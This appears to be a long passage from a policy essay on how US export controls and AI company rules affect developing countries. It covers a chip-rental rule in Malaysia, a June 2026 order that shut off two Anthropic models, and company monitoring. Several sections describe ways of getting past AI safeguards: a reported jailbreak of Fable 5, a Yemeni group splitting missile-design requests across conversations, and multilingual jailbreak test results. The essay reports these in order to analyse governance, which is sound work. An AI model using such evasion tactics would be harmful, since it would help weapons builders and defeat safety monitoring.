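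Malaysia's government chose to cooperate. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data centres not to house, lease space to or serve any of the seven. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" when asked about the American rules the next day. The government did say that only two of the three companies the United States had listed as Malaysian were actually Malaysian.

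Malaysia's consent is limited, since it took no part in drafting the rule and has no other source of equally good chips in large numbers. But it is not only following orders. It has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country since July 2025, well before the new rule, and as a trading nation it has its own reasons to avoid a reputation for smuggling.

Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The Straits Times reports that Johari told a Malaysian newspaper operators will have to declare only chips covered by American export controls. American officials will therefore decide which chips Malaysian companies must declare to their own government, and each change to the American list will change that requirement. However, the Malaysian government expects to put a wider data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.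 If the bill includes the disclosure duties, Malaysian politicians will be able to debate and amend them, which they could not do with the American rule.

Singapore's main complaint, made on 12 November, was that its authorities had received "limited information or assistance" from American counterparts during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. BIS now weighs a country's cooperation when it decides on licences, so a government could suffer for poor cooperation that was partly America's fault.

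The early economic evidence is mixed. YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November, but this was before the rule, and investors were reacting mainly to the company's links with Megaspeed. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". This is one person's opinion, and the manager also said operators sometimes reserve more electricity than they expect to use. A property consultant in Johor said investors had become choosier but had not left.

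The Malaysian bank CIMB made the most careful estimate. In its worst case, the rule disrupts data centres for six months and delays a quarter of the capacity under construction, which would take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's economic growth in 2027. The economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, so even this loss would be modest for the country, though heavy for some operators in Johor. The estimate does not include the more gradual harm to Malaysian companies if American rivals can expand without waiting for a licence.

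### Doubts about legal authority

BIS may not have the power to do all of this. Export-control law covers goods, software and technology, and for years BIS advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress for new powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed them. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), but the bill has not become law.

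The government could answer that it is regulating the chip, not the service. The supplier needs a licence because of how the buyer will use the goods, and American export law has long included such controls. This defence is stronger for new shipments than for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully years ago and has only changed its customers.

BIS announced that the US Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

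BIS issued this as an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once, and did not publish a draft for comment first. Anyone, including Malaysian companies and ministries, can comment for 60 days afterwards, and BIS may change the text. But the comment period ends only a month before existing data centres must have their licences, so an operator cannot safely wait to see whether its objections succeed.

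### How far this is a safety rule

The rule is mainly about national security and rivalry with China. In its announcement, BIS mentions technological leadership and threats to American security, but no particular danger from AI. Johnson links the use of the arms-embargo list to fears about hacking and biological weapons. Those dangers are real, and keeping computing power from a hostile army or its hackers could protect people in many countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, which have their own maritime disputes with China.

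But the rule is poorly designed for a safety purpose. The limit would not stop a company from outside the embargoed countries from renting ten thousand chips in Johor to train a dangerous model, because it depends on customers' nationality and takes almost no account of what they do. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, according to the National Law Review commentary, so it would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia that it would need a licence to rent in Johor. The sales of H200 chips to China are also hard to reconcile with the claim that renting 758 of them in Malaysia is a grave risk.

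The demand that governments stop smuggling is the part of the rule closest to a safety measure. Officials can check whether chips are still where the buyer said they would be, and Malaysia can improve its customs checks and records. In that respect, the five countries have a better chance to change their position than the middle tier had under the old plan. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan have no such chance, because better control of chips will not take a country off an arms-embargo list.

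## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two AI models

Chip controls mostly affect what foreign companies can build in the future. In June 2026, five months before the data-centre rule, the US government used the same body of law to take away a service people were already using. Within hours, Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, switched off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide.

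### From release to shutdown in three days

Earlier that year Anthropic had developed Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company held it back from general release. Only organisations chosen for a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, to repair their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. On 9 June the company released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners.

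On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) draws this account from several news outlets. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two differing accounts of the next day. An official told reporters that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat.

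The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m. in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any country, or to give access to any foreign national, even one living in the United States. The order made no exception for allies or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. It announced this the same evening in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

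### The danger and the disputed motive

Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. They published no technical details. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known.

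After two weeks of testing, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic said every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese hackers without access to Fable 5 could still use other models to do anything this jailbreak made possible.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and Amazon's report is not public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also includes a much graver account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Outside specialists mostly took the company's side. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift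 the order, and heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that a researcher who claimed to have seen Amazon's report thought the order disproportionate.

In his letter, Lutnick warned of a different danger, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). That risk does not obviously justify banning users in Ghana or Japan. Officials could reply that a Chinese agency can open an account from anywhere. They defended a worldwide licence for chips in 2025 with a similar argument.

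Many people suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which Anthropic is fighting in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly planned no similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking capabilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

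The government was also worried about other companies' models. By the end of June, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic had turned down a request before it received an order, so its harsher treatment may reflect that refusal as much as its quarrel with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) sensibly argues that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by publishing the threat and the steps needed to deal with it.

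### A private letter with worldwide effect

The order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau does not have to publish a draft, invite comments or announce the result. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The June order was the first known use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

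The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. A software company in Bengaluru that had started using Fable 5 received no warning, had no right to an explanation and had nowhere to appeal. Its contract was with Anthropic, which was obeying the law.

The order's legal basis was weak. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which raises the same doubt about the bureau's authority that the data-centre rule later did. The letter also cited a regulation that concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, not foreigners in general.

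It is a stretch to say that every foreigner who uses a model has received the technology behind it, even though some users do copy models. The government might reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained of.

Americans had several ways to press these objections. Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June, and a company called Legion Legaltech sued in a Washington court on 23 June. Foreign users had to hope that one of these efforts would succeed, or that their own governments had some influence in Washington.

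### Why local servers would not have helped

Governments that fear losing a foreign service often require the provider to keep its servers in the country. Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains that this would not have protected anyone in June, because American export law generally applies to the technology and the company that owns it, wherever the servers are. If Anthropic had run Fable 5 in a Nairobi data centre, its Kenyan users would still have been foreign nationals, and the company would have risked the same criminal and civil penalties by serving them.

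Local hosting could even have strengthened the American government's legal case. To run Fable 5 in Nairobi, Anthropic would have had to send the weights there, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export control because they are the technology itself. It is doubtful whether export controls apply when a Kenyan uses a model that stays in the United States.

An open-weight model on the same server would have kept running, but Anthropic does not publish the weights of its models.

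### What users lost

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. It was unavailable for less than three weeks, and all of Anthropic's other models, including the capable Opus 4.8, kept working. The main risk was to companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model. An order against an older model that a bank or health service had relied on for a year would have done far more damage.

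The loss of Mythos mattered more, because organisations were using it to defend computer systems. Indian government agencies and companies had gained access to Mythos Preview only days before the order, according to Asia Insurance Post's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). The order named Mythos 5 and not the Preview, so it is uncertain how many of them lost access, although Chowdhury (2026), introducing the Economic Times podcast *Mythos Blocked*, said that India "was suddenly cut off". Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they could still use the Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly lost access.

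### How access returned

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of entities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had over 100 entities, all US-based companies or federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But as of 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

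The government attached conditions. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and inform it of any malicious activity. He also kept the right to reimpose a licence "should circumstances change", as quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

These terms affect foreigners who had no part in agreeing them. If Anthropic suspects a user in Lagos of preparing a cyberattack, it has promised to tell the American government, but it has made no such promise to Nigeria's. American officials will also be able to test new models before release. Anthropic retrained its safeguards to block the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time, but they now refuse harmless programming requests more often, so users everywhere got back a slightly less useful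 product.

The outcome has some benefits for poorer countries, which are also targets of cyberattacks and gain from better testing. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Reactions in India and Africa

The order caused particular alarm in India, Anthropic's second-largest market according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The Indian Express (2026) collected the first responses. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, urged the government to steer Indian organisations towards smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese. Aakrit Vaish, who runs an investment platform for AI companies, had long argued for Indian-built AI on the grounds that the United States might one day cut off access, but he had not expected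 it to happen so soon.

Mohandas Pai, a former Infosys executive, called for an annual technology fund of 500 billion rupees, nearly five times the government's entire five-year budget for its national AI programme. The investor Hemant Mohapatra replied that talent and chips were scarcer than money, and estimated that training a very large model from scratch would cost $500–600 million. Several of these people build or finance Indian AI and stand to gain if India buys less from abroad, though that does not make their worry unreasonable.

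India's government raised the matter directly. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at its technology ministry, was in Washington on 25 June for a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. According to The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*, he told reporters that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" and that the Americans had said access would not be a problem for "trusted partners". Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports a stronger assurance, that access once given would not be withdrawn. Either version has some value to India, but the United States still decides which partners it trusts.

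African governments had no comparable meeting. Abdillahi writes that they learned of the order from the news on Monday morning, three days after it took effect. Abdillahi worries most about their bargaining power. Europe also depends on American AI, but most African countries have much less money, research capacity and computing infrastructure to fall back on, and each negotiates with Washington alone. Abdillahi therefore wants the African Union to take a common position on access to advanced models.

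### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Abdillahi compares the order to an earlier American attempt to keep a digital technology from foreigners. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, as a munition. American companies could sell it freely at home but needed a licence to export it, and many sold a weaker version abroad.

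The American edition of Netscape's web browser used 128-bit encryption keys, while the international edition effectively used 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as many. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computers. A bank in Dakar that used the international edition was therefore exposed to criminals as well as to American spies.

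Abdillahi argues that the controls ended because free alternatives made them hard to enforce, European countries jointly pressed for change, and American companies were losing sales. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP, for example, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. American courts also helped end the controls, which privacy advocates had challenged as a restriction on free speech.

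In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell ordinary encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a technical review. Embargoed states such as Sudan and Libya remained excluded. Later that year the department relaxed the rules further for the European Union and a few other rich or allied countries. African countries gained from the first change but had done little to bring it about.

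William Reinsch, who ran American export controls for much of that period, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that controls that are too strict encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop substitutes. But he also warns that lax controls are riskier than they used to be, because the United States now has a capable rival in China.

Developing countries cannot count on AI controls ending the same way as the controls on encryption. One good programmer could write the encryption program PGP, and anyone with a copy could use it indefinitely. A large AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars by Mohapatra's estimate, and a closed one stops working when its developer shuts it off. The nearest equivalent to PGP is an open-weight model, and the best of these come from China.

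### An off-switch or a brief emergency?

Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejects that description in *The Anthropic episode* (2026). He argues that the order, whether a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The evidence supports this view of the government's intentions. The order did not single out poor countries, Americans also lost access, and officials reversed it within three weeks.

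Whether or not the order was meant to target a particular country, it showed that one official could cut off every foreign user from a leading model in an afternoon, on unpublished evidence and under a law that may not have allowed it. Lutnick kept that power when he lifted the order. The episode is weaker evidence that the United States would cut off a developing country for long, or to win an unrelated dispute, because it did neither in this case.

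Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too only because it could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. The anger of American customers and security experts gave the government a reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to find out which of their users are foreign nationals, in case of further orders. Once developers can check nationality reliably, the government could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans, and far fewer people in Washington would have a reason to object.

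## What AI companies decide about users in poorer countries

AI companies were already collecting more information about their users when the June order gave them a new reason to check nationality. The companies also decide, without a government order, which countries to serve, what counts as misuse and whose accounts to close. These rules affect a programmer in Kenya every working day, while American export controls rarely do.

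### Where the models are available

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of the countries they serve. OpenAI may suspend an account used outside its listed countries. It also blocks payment methods from excluded countries, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Someone from Nairobi who goes online during a trip to Damascus may find ChatGPT still blocked after returning home.

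The table shows most of the developing countries that are missing from at least one of three lists of supported countries. The lists are Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* (April 2026), OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* (June 2026) and Google's list for programmers who use its Gemini models (June 2026).

| Country | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | No | Yes | Yes |
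| Afghanistan, Myanmar | No | Yes | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria | No | No | No |

Anthropic excludes by far the most. The 14 countries in the first three rows together have more than 500 million people, and OpenAI serves all of them except Venezuela. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* has the same main gaps as its list for programmers. Google refers people in excluded places to Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses, so they may still have a way to get access. In November 2026, 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) still listed Afghanistan, Myanmar, Yemen, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela among the places Anthropic does not serve.

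All three companies are American, and OpenAI serves Ethiopia and Somalia, so American law cannot explain these differences. Anthropic's exclusions also do not match the American arms-embargo list. It excludes Ethiopia and Mali, which are not on that list, and serves Haiti, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which are. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites general legal, regulatory and security risks but does not explain any of the African exclusions. Cost may partly explain them, since a company that expects few paying customers in South Sudan has little reason to study the legal risks there, much as banks had little reason to keep small Somali clients.

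### Owners and passports

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its country exclusions to any organisation controlled by companies from those countries, for example through majority ownership, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic explained that a government like China's can force companies to share data or help its intelligence services, even through foreign subsidiaries. This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for Myanmar, which has a military government, but harder to apply to Somalia, where the state has much less control over companies.

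A fuller version took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it covers organisations registered or headquartered in an excluded country, and those controlled by people or organisations there. A software firm in Bangkok therefore may not use Claude if its majority owner is a company in Yangon. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* adds that the ban applies to a barred organisation's staff regardless of their citizenship or location. Anthropic says the change clarifies existing rules.

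The company began to check some users' identities in April 2026, two months before the June order. It argues on its help page, archived in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, that responsible use of a powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it. Users may have to supply a government identity document and a selfie. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that access from an excluded region or unauthorised resale can trigger a check. The results looked inconsistent. Some users with Chinese passports kept their accounts after a check, while another passed a review on 31 October but lost the account after a second one on 12 November.

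Identity checks are harder on poor countries because more people there lack official proof of identity. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have none, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Few of them are likely to be paying for AI now, but identity checks could keep them from using it later.

OpenAI is also passing some of this work to other companies. Since 20 November 2026, services that connect their own users directly to its models have had to pass a review, meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. A small reseller in Lagos, for example, now has to enforce a US company's rules on its own customers.

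### How companies look for misuse

Developers screen requests with automated systems such as classifiers and probes. A classifier is an AI system that reads the text and estimates how likely it is to break the rules. A probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of a violation while the model is answering. Anthropic uses both, and its investigators study suspicious accounts in more detail.

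The mildest response is to refuse a request or give a weaker answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had agreed to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request on national-security grounds. This helps users who would otherwise blame a poor answer on the model. For more serious or repeated violations, Anthropic can warn users, suspend them or close their accounts.

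The company can also change its definition of misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the November policy bars users from building surveillance tools or asking Claude whom the police should investigate. The policy also drops a blanket ban on personalised messages to voters, though it still forbids deception and misuse of personal data. A candidate in Ghana can now use Claude for a kind of campaigning prohibited in October because Anthropic, rather than Ghana's electoral commission or parliament, changed its rule.

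### A surveillance system in Mali

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was in Mali, where soldiers took power in 2020 and the government dissolved all political parties in 2025.

A single customer used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build a system called Lakana 360. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic concluded that the customer was a consultant in Mali's capital, Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service. The system monitored about 25 million SIM cards, roughly one for every inhabitant, on all three national mobile networks. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the system also compiled dossiers on individuals.

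Anthropic alone judged this to be abuse, but it was not simply imposing a foreign standard. Malian law requires phone companies to see a court warrant before handing over certain records, and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports that the system bypassed this requirement.

Anthropic published a summary and says it generally shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". That wording doesn't specify which authorities it told. Telling the Malian government would have meant informing the state that wanted the system. Outsiders cannot easily check the finding because the main evidence is a customer's private conversations. If Anthropic was wrong about the consultant, the consultant would ordinarily have to appeal to Anthropic. Malians whose phone records the system collected have no comparable way to find out what it holds on them.

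Closing the account did not stop the surveillance, because the system ran on other models on local machines and no longer needed Claude. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some operators move to open models when the company's safeguards cause them too much trouble.

Mali was also missing from Anthropic's list of supported countries in April 2026. Ordinary Malians who obeyed the rules could not use the service, but a consultant working for the security services still got access.

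### Missiles in Yemen and political comments in the Philippines

Yemen was not on the list either. A group in northern Yemen, most of which the Houthi movement controls, used Claude to write guidance and flight-control software for three weapons programmes. According to unwire.hk, one was for a guided rocket and another for a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, enough to reach most of Saudi Arabia. The group divided the work among many conversations so that no single request revealed the whole plan.

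Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of these requests and missed others. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had produced a working weapon. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic, yapay zeka modellerinin bazı konvansiyonel silahların üretiminde kullanıldığını tespit etti* reports that Anthropic closed the accounts and shared its findings with public and private bodies. Few people outside the group would want it to have kept access, but the public must rely on the company's account of what happened.

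A case in the Philippines is less clear-cut. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to a marketing company in Manila, which had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Paying people to praise a politician is an old practice, but OpenAI objected to the pretence that the comments came from ordinary people. OpenAI may have been right, but the Philippines has courts, an election commission and a lively press that could have judged the matter, which is much less true of Mali.

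Scientists can be even harder to judge. Anthropic's 2026 report includes five cases in which researchers might have been using its models to develop biological weapons. The company withheld their names, countries and institutions because they were working scientists and it could not establish that they meant harm. In May, one researcher asked for help with a grant application for a project, planned for a military research institute, to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous or transmissible. Mosquitoes spread chikungunya through much of the tropics, so laboratories in poorer countries have good reasons to study it. Anonymity protects researchers who may be innocent, but it also prevents other virologists from saying whether the company misunderstood the work.

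### Who gets the restricted models

Companies also decide who can use the models they hold back from general release. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its software-repair programme, in April 2026. The first partners were mostly large American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, along with the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic later announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries.

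India is the clearest example of a developing country in the programme. Some of its agencies and companies gained access in early June. It had a strong claim because it has a large software industry and many systems that attackers would like to enter. A small country has a weaker claim under the same criterion, because its power company or tax office may be critical at home but matters little to the rest of the world.

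Small countries still gain from the programme. If a partner repairs a flaw in Linux or a common web browser, users in Malawi get the repair too. But nobody at Apple will look for flaws in software that only Malawi's tax office uses. The office needs access to a similar model, or a partner willing to do the work, before criminals get a model as good. Project Glasswing gives the office no right to either, and after June the US government also had a say.

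### Safeguards in African and Asian languages

A company can monitor its users closely and still protect them poorly if its safeguards work best in English. In 2023 researchers at Brown University tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with 520 harmful requests. In English, it gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 per cent. When the researchers translated each request into several languages with little text online, including Zulu, it gave harmful answers to 79 per cent in at least one of them.

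OpenAI has long since replaced that model, and later tests suggest a smaller gap. In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise with public bodies from Kenya, Japan, France and other countries. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered five areas, including violent crime, privacy and attempts to get round the safeguards. Protection was generally a little weaker outside English, and it was weakest against attempts to get round the safeguards.

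Human reviewers and an AI model both graded the answers, and they sometimes disagreed. Such disagreement affects monitoring too, because companies rely on AI systems to spot misuse. A system that reads Kiswahili poorly could miss fraud or flag a nurse's legitimate request.

An earlier Singaporean exercise, with results published in February 2025, invited people from nine Asian countries to provoke culturally biased answers from four models. About two-thirds of the successful attempts were in Asian languages and the rest in English. It tested for prejudice, which is a different problem from help with crime. Neither exercise covered the best models of late 2026, so the size of the current gap is uncertain.

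A Hausa speaker in Nigeria could face intrusive checks and still be poorly protected from fraud. The developer may ask for a passport and scan every message, while its model is more likely to help a swindler who writes in Hausa than one who writes in English.

### Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda

Some governments have welcomed AI companies. In November 2025 Anthropic, the Rwandan government and ALX, an African training company, announced that they would introduce Chidi, a learning assistant built on Claude, and train up to 2,000 teachers and some civil servants. In February 2026 Anthropic and the government signed a three-year memorandum that extended their work to health and other public services. Government programmers receive training, access to Claude and some free usage. The health ministry hopes the technology will help it eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and deaths in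 childbirth.

The main objection to such deals is that they create dependence. Once programmers have designed a clinic's software around Claude, moving it to another model takes time and money, and Anthropic can raise its prices when the free usage runs out. An American order could also interrupt the service, as the June order did for the newest models.

Where data is stored is a further difficulty. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* offers to keep customers' data and processing within Europe, the United States, Canada and parts of the Asia-Pacific region, but names no location in Africa. Rwanda's 2021 data-protection law requires organisations to store personal data in the country unless they have permission to keep it elsewhere. If the health ministry wants to store patients' records with Claude, it will probably need that permission.

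Rwanda's government can reply that it gains benefits it could not soon produce alone. Trained teachers and programmers would keep most of their skills if the country changed supplier. Rwanda has also avoided relying on one company, so it can bargain with two competing suppliers. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation chose it as the first country in a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics.

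Rwanda's consent is more convincing than Malaysia's acceptance of the chip rule, because Rwanda negotiated the terms and could have declined them. But the consent came from the government, and Rwandans who dislike the deal have little chance to reverse it, because President Paul Kagame officially won 99 per cent of the vote in 2024 and the army and security services have a record of intimidating opponents. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, since it would have to punish a government whose partnership it advertises if a Rwandan agency used Claude to build a surveillance tool.

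### Appeals, courts and foreign law

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its Transparency Hub (2026). In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic 2026). Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 to 11 per cent.

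Users appealed fewer than 4 per cent of the bans, which would make sense if most of the accounts were fake or automated. Even so, the company accepted that it had wrongly banned tens of thousands of users in half a year. The figures are worldwide totals, so they cannot show whether it makes more mistakes about Nigerians than about Canadians.

To appeal successfully, a user also has to know what to contest. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026) collects complaints from paying customers. One developer lost a paid account on 3 October and was told only that it had violated the usage policy, not which clause. The company rejected a second appeal and called its decision final. The article is sensational and gives only the users' side, but a notice this vague would make any appeal difficult.

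Europeans have more help from the law. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which EU law requires for certain features of Claude, describes the company's enforcement and complaint handling. The company's transparency page has no similar report for any developing country.

Users can sue in theory, but the standard consumer terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI apply California law to most of them, and few people in Dhaka could afford a dispute in California over a $20 subscription. A local court may claim authority anyway. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, over posts that had allegedly inflamed violence in Ethiopia. A similar ruling against an AI developer would let Kenyans sue in their own country, though the process would be slow and the company might resist enforcement.

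American agencies can also request users' data under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, including the content of messages and account information. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 national-security letters, orders and directives for 2024, and publishes these figures after a one-year delay. The number is small, but such requests are usually secret, so a user in Lagos would be unlikely to learn of one. Anthropic also promised in June to report malicious activity, which gives American officials another source of information. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) describes this duty as immediate.

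### Private monitoring or state control?

The companies have a good argument that their monitoring prevents crime. Anthropic closed 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its later investigations uncovered attacks on poorer countries. A Russian espionage group broke into a North African government's technology authority and copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. Two students in China obtained citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia. Anthropic discovered these thefts after they had happened, but closing the accounts made further attacks harder.

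Monitoring can also protect people from governments. In June 2026 Anthropic closed an account being used to build a commercial system for spying on people in Iran and the Gulf. The system was not yet in use. Klein told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target.

Companies can also argue that they interfere less than a state would. A developer that can identify one abusive customer doesn't need to cut off a whole country, as the June order did. This argument supports monitoring usage better than it supports Anthropic's country list, which excludes everyone in Ethiopia whatever their purpose.

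Letting local governments make these decisions would not necessarily make the decisions more accountable to citizens. In Mali, the state behind Lakana 360 would have decided whether the system was abusive. An independent panel could do better if it had access to the evidence and members from the countries concerned. Meta has funded a similar panel, the Oversight Board, since 2020. The board includes members from Africa, Asia and Latin America and can overturn the company's decisions about particular posts. It hears only a tiny share of disputes and depends on Meta's money, but a Ghanaian user can at least submit a case to people outside the company.

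## Proposals to license computing power worldwide, and the nuclear precedent

When Anthropic closed the Malian consultant's account, the surveillance system kept running on open models and local machines. Compute licensing would control large machines directly by requiring permission for big training runs in any country. No international body issues such permits today, but some proposals are detailed enough to show who would have power over whom. Most borrow from the rules on nuclear technology, which developing countries have lived under for more than half a century.

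### How a licence would work

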